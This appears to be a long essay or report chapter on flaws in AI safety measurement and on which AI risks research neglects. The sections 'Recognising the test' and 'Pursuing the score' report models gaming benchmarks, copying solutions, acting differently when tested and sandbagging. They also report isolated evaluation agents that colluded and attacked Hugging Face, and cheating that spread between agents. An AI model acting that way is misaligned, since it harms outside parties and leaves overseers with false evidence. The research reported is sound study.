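OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3 per cent to 80.3 per cent in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score only about 70 per cent, so the best models must have passed some of the broken tasks, some of which accept incomplete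 work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

These errors affect safety as well as marketing, because OpenAI tracks how well models can write software as part of its safety policy. If a model has seen the answers, it looks more capable than it is, and the company may tighten safeguards sooner than necessary. Tests that reject correct answers lead the company to underestimate the model, so the safeguards may come too late.

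### Recognising the test

Using new test problems protects against leaks, but a model can still recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that models increasingly do this. Diesel cars that ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road caused a similar problem, although engineers had designed them to do so.

This could make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves 10 per cent of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, researchers will see it misbehave in 2 per cent of them. If the next version recognises 95 per cent, that rate will fall to 0.5 per cent. The new version will look four times as safe, although it behaves the same in real use.

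Test recognition most undermines the results that would reassure a company, such as a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation or a clean record on a test of honesty. A model that recognizes a test could fail on purpose or behave well only while it is being tested. A high score on a fresh test of ability remains good evidence, because a model can't fake an ability it lacks.

### Pursuing the score

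Amodei and colleagues described an imaginary case of reward hacking, in which a cleaning robot switched off its own vision to stop seeing any mess. Researchers now see real cases. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) found that training could make agents chase a score they could see. The agents kept chasing the score in new kinds of work, at the expense of the real task.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers. Like the factories that adjusted their output to earn HFC-23 credits,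 the agents pursued what the scheme counted rather than its purpose.

Faults in the benchmark contributed to the cheating. Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had impossible tasks, which the benchmark's designers had not intended. A broken task can make a score inaccurate and also leave an agent with no honest way to pass. The agents also wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had reached their answers. The result was harm to an outside company as well as a misleading score.

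It is less clear how far the agents influenced one another. METR relied heavily on AI tools to read the records and warned that these tools were often unreliable. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the others unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that joined may therefore have been more willing to cheat from the start.

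Controlled experiments avoid that difficulty by giving similar agents different information. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received programming problems with a faulty test that it could pass only by cheating, and the instructions forbade cheating. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault. The table gives results from several of the experiments.

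| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| In a network of 256 agents, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |
| In a network of 256 agents, no cheating neighbour | 2% |

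Vaid came close to directly testing what happens when a measure becomes a target. When the instructions included a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing any other agent do so. Only 4 of 68 cheated when that sentence was left out.

Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated, and it reported the fault in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and 2 after two. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem contained a faulty test, so the percentages don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

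A case at Google DeepMind suggests that the spread also occurs outside such experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematics with a shared library of accepted proofs. The library included fraudulent proofs that an automatic checker had accepted, and agents looking for good techniques found those instead.

### The case for imperfect tests

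Much of this evidence against benchmarks comes from testing. Without a test of sycophancy, it would have been hard to show that more capable models were worse at resisting their users' opinions. Vaid adapted an existing benchmark to measure cheating and found a large difference between models, which people relying on a general impression might have missed. The difference between companies that *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports also gives buyers and regulators a reason to ask what the safer developers are doing.

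Designers can also protect tests from some of these problems. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some tasks back and generating new ones automatically. Yu and colleagues point to benchmarks that draw fresh material from news and online forums. OpenAI wants more tests that experts write in private, although it admits that these cost more. But outsiders can't easily check a private test for faults, and a model may recognise it as a test even if it has never seen the questions.

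Publishing a benchmark makes its faults easier to find. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person's audit of the whole benchmark, which found that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks were unsolvable. The research group Epoch AI labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Nobody could examine a company's private opinion of its model in the same way. OpenAI says that AI models have made such audits much easier, because they can inspect every task and every attempted solution.

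Faults in a benchmark may remain even after someone reports them. The LessWrong writer reported the problems to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply. Ren and colleagues warned in 2024 that accuracy on one part of BBQ mostly tracked capability, and that Google DeepMind had reported it as a safety result. Two years later, BBQ accuracy was often the only evidence about bias that companies published. By contrast, OpenAI abandoned its recommended coding benchmark within five months. A likely reason for the difference is that companies need accurate measures of coding ability to improve their products, and have less to gain from replacing a bias test on which their models already do well.

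## Which AI risks research leaves out and whether measurement is the cause

Weak safety tests would matter less if researchers also paid plenty of attention to risks that have no test. In 2026, researchers used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. The model classed 2,328, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety papers and assigned each a single topic.

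| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Adversarial robustness and red-teaming (attacking models to find or fix their weaknesses) | 584 | 25% |
| Alignment training (training models to act as people intend) | 457 | 20% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 2% |
| Governance, strategy and forecasting | 34 | 1% |
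| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of the kind MIRI produced) | 27 | 1% |
| Everything else | 106 | 5% |

These conferences favor technical work. Lawyers and economists publish elsewhere, and many safety researchers put their results on their own websites. The sorting also put ethics and fairness in a separate category, so the table omits most papers on discrimination. The count of 34 papers therefore covers only the governance research that appears at engineers' conferences.

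The table doesn't suggest that benchmarks alone set the agenda. Interpretability is the largest topic, and most work on it is not benchmark work. Dangerous-capability evaluations, the tests that company safety policies depend on, account for only 55 papers.

### After the product is released

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 generative AI papers published by five leading companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It classes 1,178 as safety and reliability research. The companies concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release and increasingly left research on bias to the universities.

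Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words about medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and other areas where AI products could do harm. About 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers matched. After dividing joint papers among their institutions, they counted only six company papers and 16 university papers on how AI influences people's behaviour. None covered addiction or emotional attachment, although the companion service Character.AI already faced lawsuits over teenagers' self-harm.

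A keyword search like this is crude. It would miss a paper on loneliness that used none of the chosen words, and it counted papers on reward hacking as research on human behaviour. The percentages are also shares of all the generative AI papers, most of which are not about safety. But a separate check, which used AI models to read abstracts, supported the same conclusion. It suggested that only 15 to 35 per cent of papers on testing dealt substantively with what happens after release.

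AI ethics research covers some of the subjects that AI safety research leaves out. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 AI safety papers with 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. Only the ethics papers focused much on racial disparities, working conditions, environmental harms and people's inability to appeal against automated decisions. Catastrophes, collusion between AI agents and tampering with an agent's rewards were major topics only in the safety papers. Researchers in both fields worried about opaque models, poor benchmarks and weak governance.

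Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 95.4 per cent of the papers from the two fields did not engage in any depth with the other field or combine its concerns with their own. This is less serious than it sounds, because a paper on one way of attacking a model has no particular reason to discuss hiring law. The separation mainly harms work on subjects that lie between the fields, because researchers in each field can assume the other is handling them.

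### Risks that no single model contains

In 2019 most people who wrote about AI risk divided it into misuse, where somebody behaves maliciously or unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its designers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. A technology can also create structural risk by changing the situation in which people make decisions, even if it works perfectly and nobody misuses it. Some historians think European railways did this in 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which may have helped turn a crisis into a world war.

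Their main AI example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off its emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its rivals, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Commentators had first blamed the car's vision system, but a better score for that system would not have changed the engineers' decision or the pressures behind it.

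Competition can also make one company's caution ineffective. Suppose two companies compete for 100 customers, and each can release a model now or spend three months testing it first. If they make the same choice, they get 50 customers each. If only one tests, it gets 20 and its rival gets 80. The cautious company loses 30 customers, and 80 of the 100 still use an untested model. Both companies might prefer to test if each could be sure that the other would, but neither can get that assurance by testing a model.

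Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists structural risks, which it calls "a much bigger category", alongside misuse, misalignment and mistakes. The company's strategy concentrates on misuse and misalignment because each structural risk often needs its own approach, though it expects much of that technical work to help with structural risks too. Here, the lack of a method that would work for more than one structural risk is a bigger obstacle than the lack of a measure.

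### Measuring a gradual loss of influence

Gradual disempowerment is a structural risk that raises the field's original question of who will control the future. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without any AI system turning on them. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people's work and participation. Competition gives companies and states a reason to replace people wherever AI does better. As institutions need people less, people have less power to make them serve human interests, and may eventually be unable to regain it.

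Kulveit and colleagues cite Paul Christiano's 2019 warning that machine learning would make people better at getting "what we can measure" and that this could cause a slow catastrophe. On this view, measurable targets are part of the danger as well as a possible reason for overlooking it. A system very good at raising sales or approval ratings may do so at the expense of things those figures don't measure.

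*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that these scenarios assume unhindered technological progress, although society can slow or redirect technology. Part of this assumption now looks reasonable because AI capabilities have advanced so fast in 2026. But the objection still applies to the later steps of the argument, because better models do not by themselves make a court or ministry hand over its decisions.

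Researchers have no agreed way to measure gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues wanted researchers to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, find the points at which that loss of influence becomes critical, and test possible remedies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that control may decline in steps too subtle to detect before it is gone. It calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, even one limited to military AI, and suggests that studies of trends over time might then give early warning.

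*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) places human agency on a scale from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence), but offers this only as shorthand. The scale doesn't show how influence is distributed. A score of 0.5 could describe a country where everybody has a moderate say, or one where half the people decide everything. A low score also can't show that the loss is permanent, which depends on whether people still have a realistic way to recover their influence.

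The largest study so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looks at individuals. It used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Two of its researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study describes people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, or their value judgements or actions do not reflect their own values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has a satellite navigation device is no more disempowered by this definition.

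The most common severe problem, the potential to distort a user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Problems were more common when people discussed relationships. Some users repeatedly asked Claude to write their romantic messages and seemed to send them unchanged. Others regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, because the words did not feel like their own.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they were interested in every kind of disempowerment but chose one that was "tractable to investigate". Privacy restrictions also limited them to single conversations. They mostly rated the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a user did next. Their measure would miss much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. If a company replaced its whole staff with AI agents, the former employees could lose their influence over it without having a worrying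 conversation with a chatbot.

The study did find a problem with another measure, user approval. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Developers often train models on human preferences, so a developer who aimed only for approval could increase that potential. Such conversations also seem to have become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this result comes from conversations on which users chose to send feedback, and the kind of user who does so may have changed.

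Researchers can also learn about social effects from public sources. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, cites a study of a ChatGPT forum where discussions of attachment and emotional dependence increased sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on the subject. The agenda still describes research on AI's effects on society as "greatly under-emphasized" and attributes this to the difficulty of studying future effects that spread through whole systems.

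### Searching where the light is

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), independent researcher John Wentworth argues that most AI safety researchers choose problems because they are easy, not because humanity's survival is likely to depend on them. He compares them to the drunk in an old joke who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where he can see.

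The essay explains this with two invented newcomers. Alice spends a few months working on how to get a model to reveal what it knows, realises she has made no headway, and moves to another subject. Bob picks an easier problem and soon has results. Funders can see that he has made progress on something, but find it much harder to judge whether his work makes humanity safer, and they give him another grant. After this has happened many times, the field consists mostly of people like Bob, even if nobody has behaved cynically.

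Wentworth adds that companies prefer safety theories that let them keep building, and that newcomers tend to turn away from a hard problem as soon as they see no way to start. As a remedy, Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a physics PhD graduate.

Wentworth's essay assumes that most of the field works on the wrong problems and tries only to explain why. It concedes that the easy problems might be the right ones, in which case the same process would do no harm. The small number of conference papers on agent foundations is consistent with his complaint, though theorists often publish elsewhere.

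Critics who think the field is too narrow disagree on how to broaden it. Wentworth wants more work on the hardest technical questions. In the 2025 essay *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, Casper also argues that technically trained people have chosen the problems they know how to solve, but wants them to put more effort into government capacity, transparency and preparing for disasters. Casper points out that nuclear weapons already do what their owners want, so the remaining danger comes from the institutions that control them.

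The history of machine learning gives the streetlight argument some support. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that benchmarks affect which ideas survive long enough to become useful. Researchers had tried machine translation with neural networks by 1997, but statistical methods dominated until about 2014, when neural networks had enough data and computing power to compete. The benchmarks correctly showed which method worked better at the time, but not which would work better with faster computers. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that benchmarks delayed the change without preventing it. Such a delay might be acceptable in translation, but it could matter far more in safety research if powerful AI arrives before the better methods are adopted.

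### Problems that leaders can see

In 2025 the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that good safety research could sometimes make people less safe. Company leaders and policymakers hesitate to release an AI system while a legible problem, meaning one they can see and understand, remains unsolved. Illegible problems are obscure or hard to explain, so leaders may release the system without noticing them. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, which leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

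Suppose leaders will release a very powerful system as soon as researchers solve the legible problems, which will take 10 years, while the illegible problems will take 15. People will then live with the system for five years before researchers solve everything. If extra effort solves the legible problems in six years, this dangerous period grows to nine years. If researchers instead explain the illegible problems well enough that leaders wait for those too, it disappears. Dai therefore considers making an illegible problem legible almost as good as solving it.

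The argument depends on leaders holding back a release until obvious problems are solved. Sceptics pointed out that about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If leaders ignore even obvious problems, solving them will not speed up a release, and explaining obscure ones will not delay it. Anthropic took a middle course with Claude Opus 4, releasing it with stricter safeguards.

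Another reply, which Dai attributes to Christiano, is that researchers may have to solve legible problems first. For example, they might need experience aligning present models before they can learn to align models whose work people can no longer check. Dai responds that there may be problems that are even less legible, and that working on those would be safer and more valuable.

Measurement is often a quick way to make a problem clear to leaders, though they can understand one without a number. ProPublica did this for racial bias in risk scores by publishing error rates. By Dai's argument, a measurement helps when it exposes a neglected problem, but may do harm when leaders see a good score and conclude that no important problems remain.

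### The case for starting with experiments

People who prefer testable problems can point to the history of AI. Lotfi and colleagues describe how, from 1956 to 1987, researchers had rival theories of intelligence but no shared standard for judging them, which contributed to cycles of excitement and disappointment. American funders, notably the defence research agency DARPA, then encouraged researchers to compete on fixed tasks with shared data. This let researchers compare their methods directly and build on one another's results, and it made progress easier to see.

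Researchers are similarly turning the fear that people will lose control of AI into experiments, by testing some of the abilities this would require. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists studies of whether models can copy themselves, resist being shut down or improve the software around them. It cautions that these studies show component abilities and do not establish that present systems could escape human control entirely. Even so, researchers who disagree can now run the same experiment, which they could not do with Bostrom's paperclip story.

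Technical work can also be necessary but not enough. One reply to Casper compares AI with research on dangerous viruses. In this comparison, some people should invent more secure laboratories, others should persuade scientists to use them, and others can argue that certain experiments should not happen at all. Inventing precautions isn't a waste of time just because a scientist ignores them.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks technical work is useless, but it doesn't settle how much of the field's effort should go into that work. Lotfi and colleagues also doubt that benchmarks will succeed in safety as they have in the rest of AI. They argue that whether a machine can perform an intelligent task doesn't depend on who evaluates it, whereas people have to decide together what counts as aligned or safe. Even after an experiment shows what a model does, people still have to judge whether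 that is acceptable.

### A word that covers more

Some scholars think AI safety has broadened. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) borrows an idea from psychology, where researchers have noticed that words for harm gradually come to cover more. In the 1970s, for example, bullying meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a more powerful child towards a weaker one. It now includes adults shunning a colleague. A concept can spread horizontally to new kinds of harm or vertically to milder ones.

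Fearnley and Habli compare AI safety with safety engineering, which mainly tries to prevent unacceptable risks to human health, property and the environment. AI safety has broadened to include systemic injustice, human extinction and emotional well-being. They expect the broader meaning to encourage more complete risk assessments and make developers state which harms they mean. But it has also caused disputes, and a term that covers every problem gives little practical guidance. After the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

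Whether the field has broadened depends on where one starts its history. Human extinction was a later addition to the concerns of safety engineering, but it was Yudkowsky and Bostrom's original concern. The meaning of safety can also narrow. Britain's AI Safety Institute once considered discrimination and effects on democracy relevant to safety, but it has since become the AI Security Institute.

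A broader definition of risk also does not necessarily change what researchers do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes systemic risks one of its three main categories, alongside misuse and malfunctions. The Singapore agenda added societal resilience as a fourth main area in 2026, because rising numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. The new area includes monitoring AI after release, responding to incidents and building infrastructure to identify AI agents. This expands the agenda to cover what happens when safeguards fail, but it is still limited to technical research and excludes AI policy research.

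### Is measurement the cause?

The neglected risks are mostly hard to measure, but other causes could produce the same pattern.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | What the data show |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Topics with agreed benchmarks get the most papers | Interpretability comes first, and there are few papers on dangerous-capability tests |
| Company incentives | Companies neglect the effects of their products much more than universities do | 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers covered high-risk uses |
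| Safety funders | Most safety papers have links to those funders or the groups they support | In 2026, 150 of 954 papers had a known link to a safety organisation or funder |
| Publication venues | The missing subjects appear in other places | Ethics conferences cover many of them |
| New systems to study | Research grows once large models arrive, mainly on topics that need them | There were 48 papers in 2022, 370 in 2024 and 999 in 2026, even without NeurIPS |

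To attract research, a topic seems to need an experiment that a small team can finish, and a benchmark is only one way to provide that. This looser version of the measurement explanation fits better than the simple one, because the largest topic has few agreed scores. An interpretability researcher can change something inside a model, see what happens and publish the result within months. Nobody can experiment on an arms race or a whole labour market in this way. Benchmarks have a stronger effect on which risks people test for, as the review of 210 safety benchmarks showed.

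Company incentives are probably part of the explanation, since companies may hesitate to publish research that could hurt sales or help someone sue them. The small difference between companies and universities suggests that these incentives are not the only cause, but companies also affect what universities can study. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies rarely share their records of how people use their products. Company papers on generative AI also averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers, so companies' choice of subjects may influence researchers elsewhere.

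Strauss and colleagues also blame a philosophy of existential risk in which the model itself is the source of danger. Funders who hold this view helped build the field, but they can't have paid directly for most of its recent growth. Five of the nine conference papers in 2019 had a known link to a safety organisation or funder, compared with about one in six in 2026. These counts miss some links, and they don't show whether funded papers cover a narrower range of topics than the rest. Funders also support work that never reaches these conferences. The reply to Casper includes a guess, made without knowing the actual ratio, that Open Philanthropy spends as much on governance and outreach as on technical alignment.

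Governance looks so small largely because of the choice of venues. Governance, strategy and forecasting make up 1 per cent of the conference papers, while the July 2026 database of the field's history classes about two fifths of recent events as something other than technical safety. But the Singapore agenda also describes research on social effects as neglected, even though its contributors include people from governments and policy institutes, who know what is published elsewhere.

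The arrival of large models best fits the timing of the changes in research. The number of papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, interpretability overtook adversarial robustness in 2023, and research on deceptive models and dangerous capabilities grew from almost nothing. The same models also reached hundreds of millions of users. If having something new to study were enough to make research grow, research on those users and their institutions should have grown quickly too, but Strauss and colleagues found little of it by March 2025.

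The gaps therefore most likely have a combination of causes. New models attracted researchers, who found it easier to finish experiments on a model than on the society around it, partly because companies did not share their data on how people used their products. Measurement made some of these experiments possible, but the lack of a benchmark does not explain most of the gaps. The conversation study offers a small test of whether it explains the gap in research on disempowerment. If other researchers adopt the study's method and this research grows while access to company data stays the same, the lack of a measure was probably limiting it.

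### A comparison with climate campaigning

*Notes from the other existential risk*, an August 2026 essay by someone who had spent most of their career working on climate change, compares the climate and AI safety movements. It argues that the 1.5°C target focused attention and helped campaigners hold governments to account, but that many people came to see it as a cliff edge. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that they had not lost and that every fraction of a degree still mattered.

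The climate practitioner sees the same danger in arguments about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Debates about when it will arrive, and which benchmark will show it, can lead people to think that AI will become dangerous on a particular day. The practitioner prefers to look for preparations that make sense under several forecasts. The same caution applies to Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress, since the danger changes little between a speed-up of 1.9 and one of 2.0.

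Climate campaigners also neglected work that did not directly cut emissions. For years many of them treated adaptation to a warmer world as surrender. Al Gore called faith in adaptation "a kind of laziness" in 1992, but had changed his mind by 2008. The practitioner worries that AI safety could make the same mistake by treating technical alignment and governance as the real work and helping societies adapt to AI as a distraction.

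Climate campaigners also made the mistake of talking more about scientific consensus and net zero than about people's daily lives. AI safety advocates tend to lead with bioweapons, coups and cyberattacks. In a survey by Anthropic, 64 per cent of people were concerned about job losses, while 27 per cent were concerned about AI acting against human wishes, the lowest share for any concern. A movement that ignores popular concerns will find it harder to win public support, even though those concerns don't show how serious a risk is.

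The remaining lessons are about politics. Many campaigners had dismissed China as an obstacle, but it now makes more than 80 per cent of the world's solar panels. They also expected too much from crises, which seldom bring lasting change without a broad movement and ideas ready to use. For this reason, the practitioner expected the shock over the July attack on Hugging Face to fade.

The essay acknowledges that AI differs from climate change in several ways. Billions of people cause carbon emissions, while only a few companies build the most advanced AI, which might make AI easier to control. But AI's large potential benefits, such as a cure for cancer, make restraint harder to defend than it is for fossil fuels. AI safety researchers also may not have the many years that climate scientists had to build a consensus.

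The two movements also differ in what they can measure. A target for carbon dioxide leaves out a great deal, but meeting it slows global warming. AI safety has no comparable quantity. A model that refuses more harmful requests may be no less likely to escape human control.
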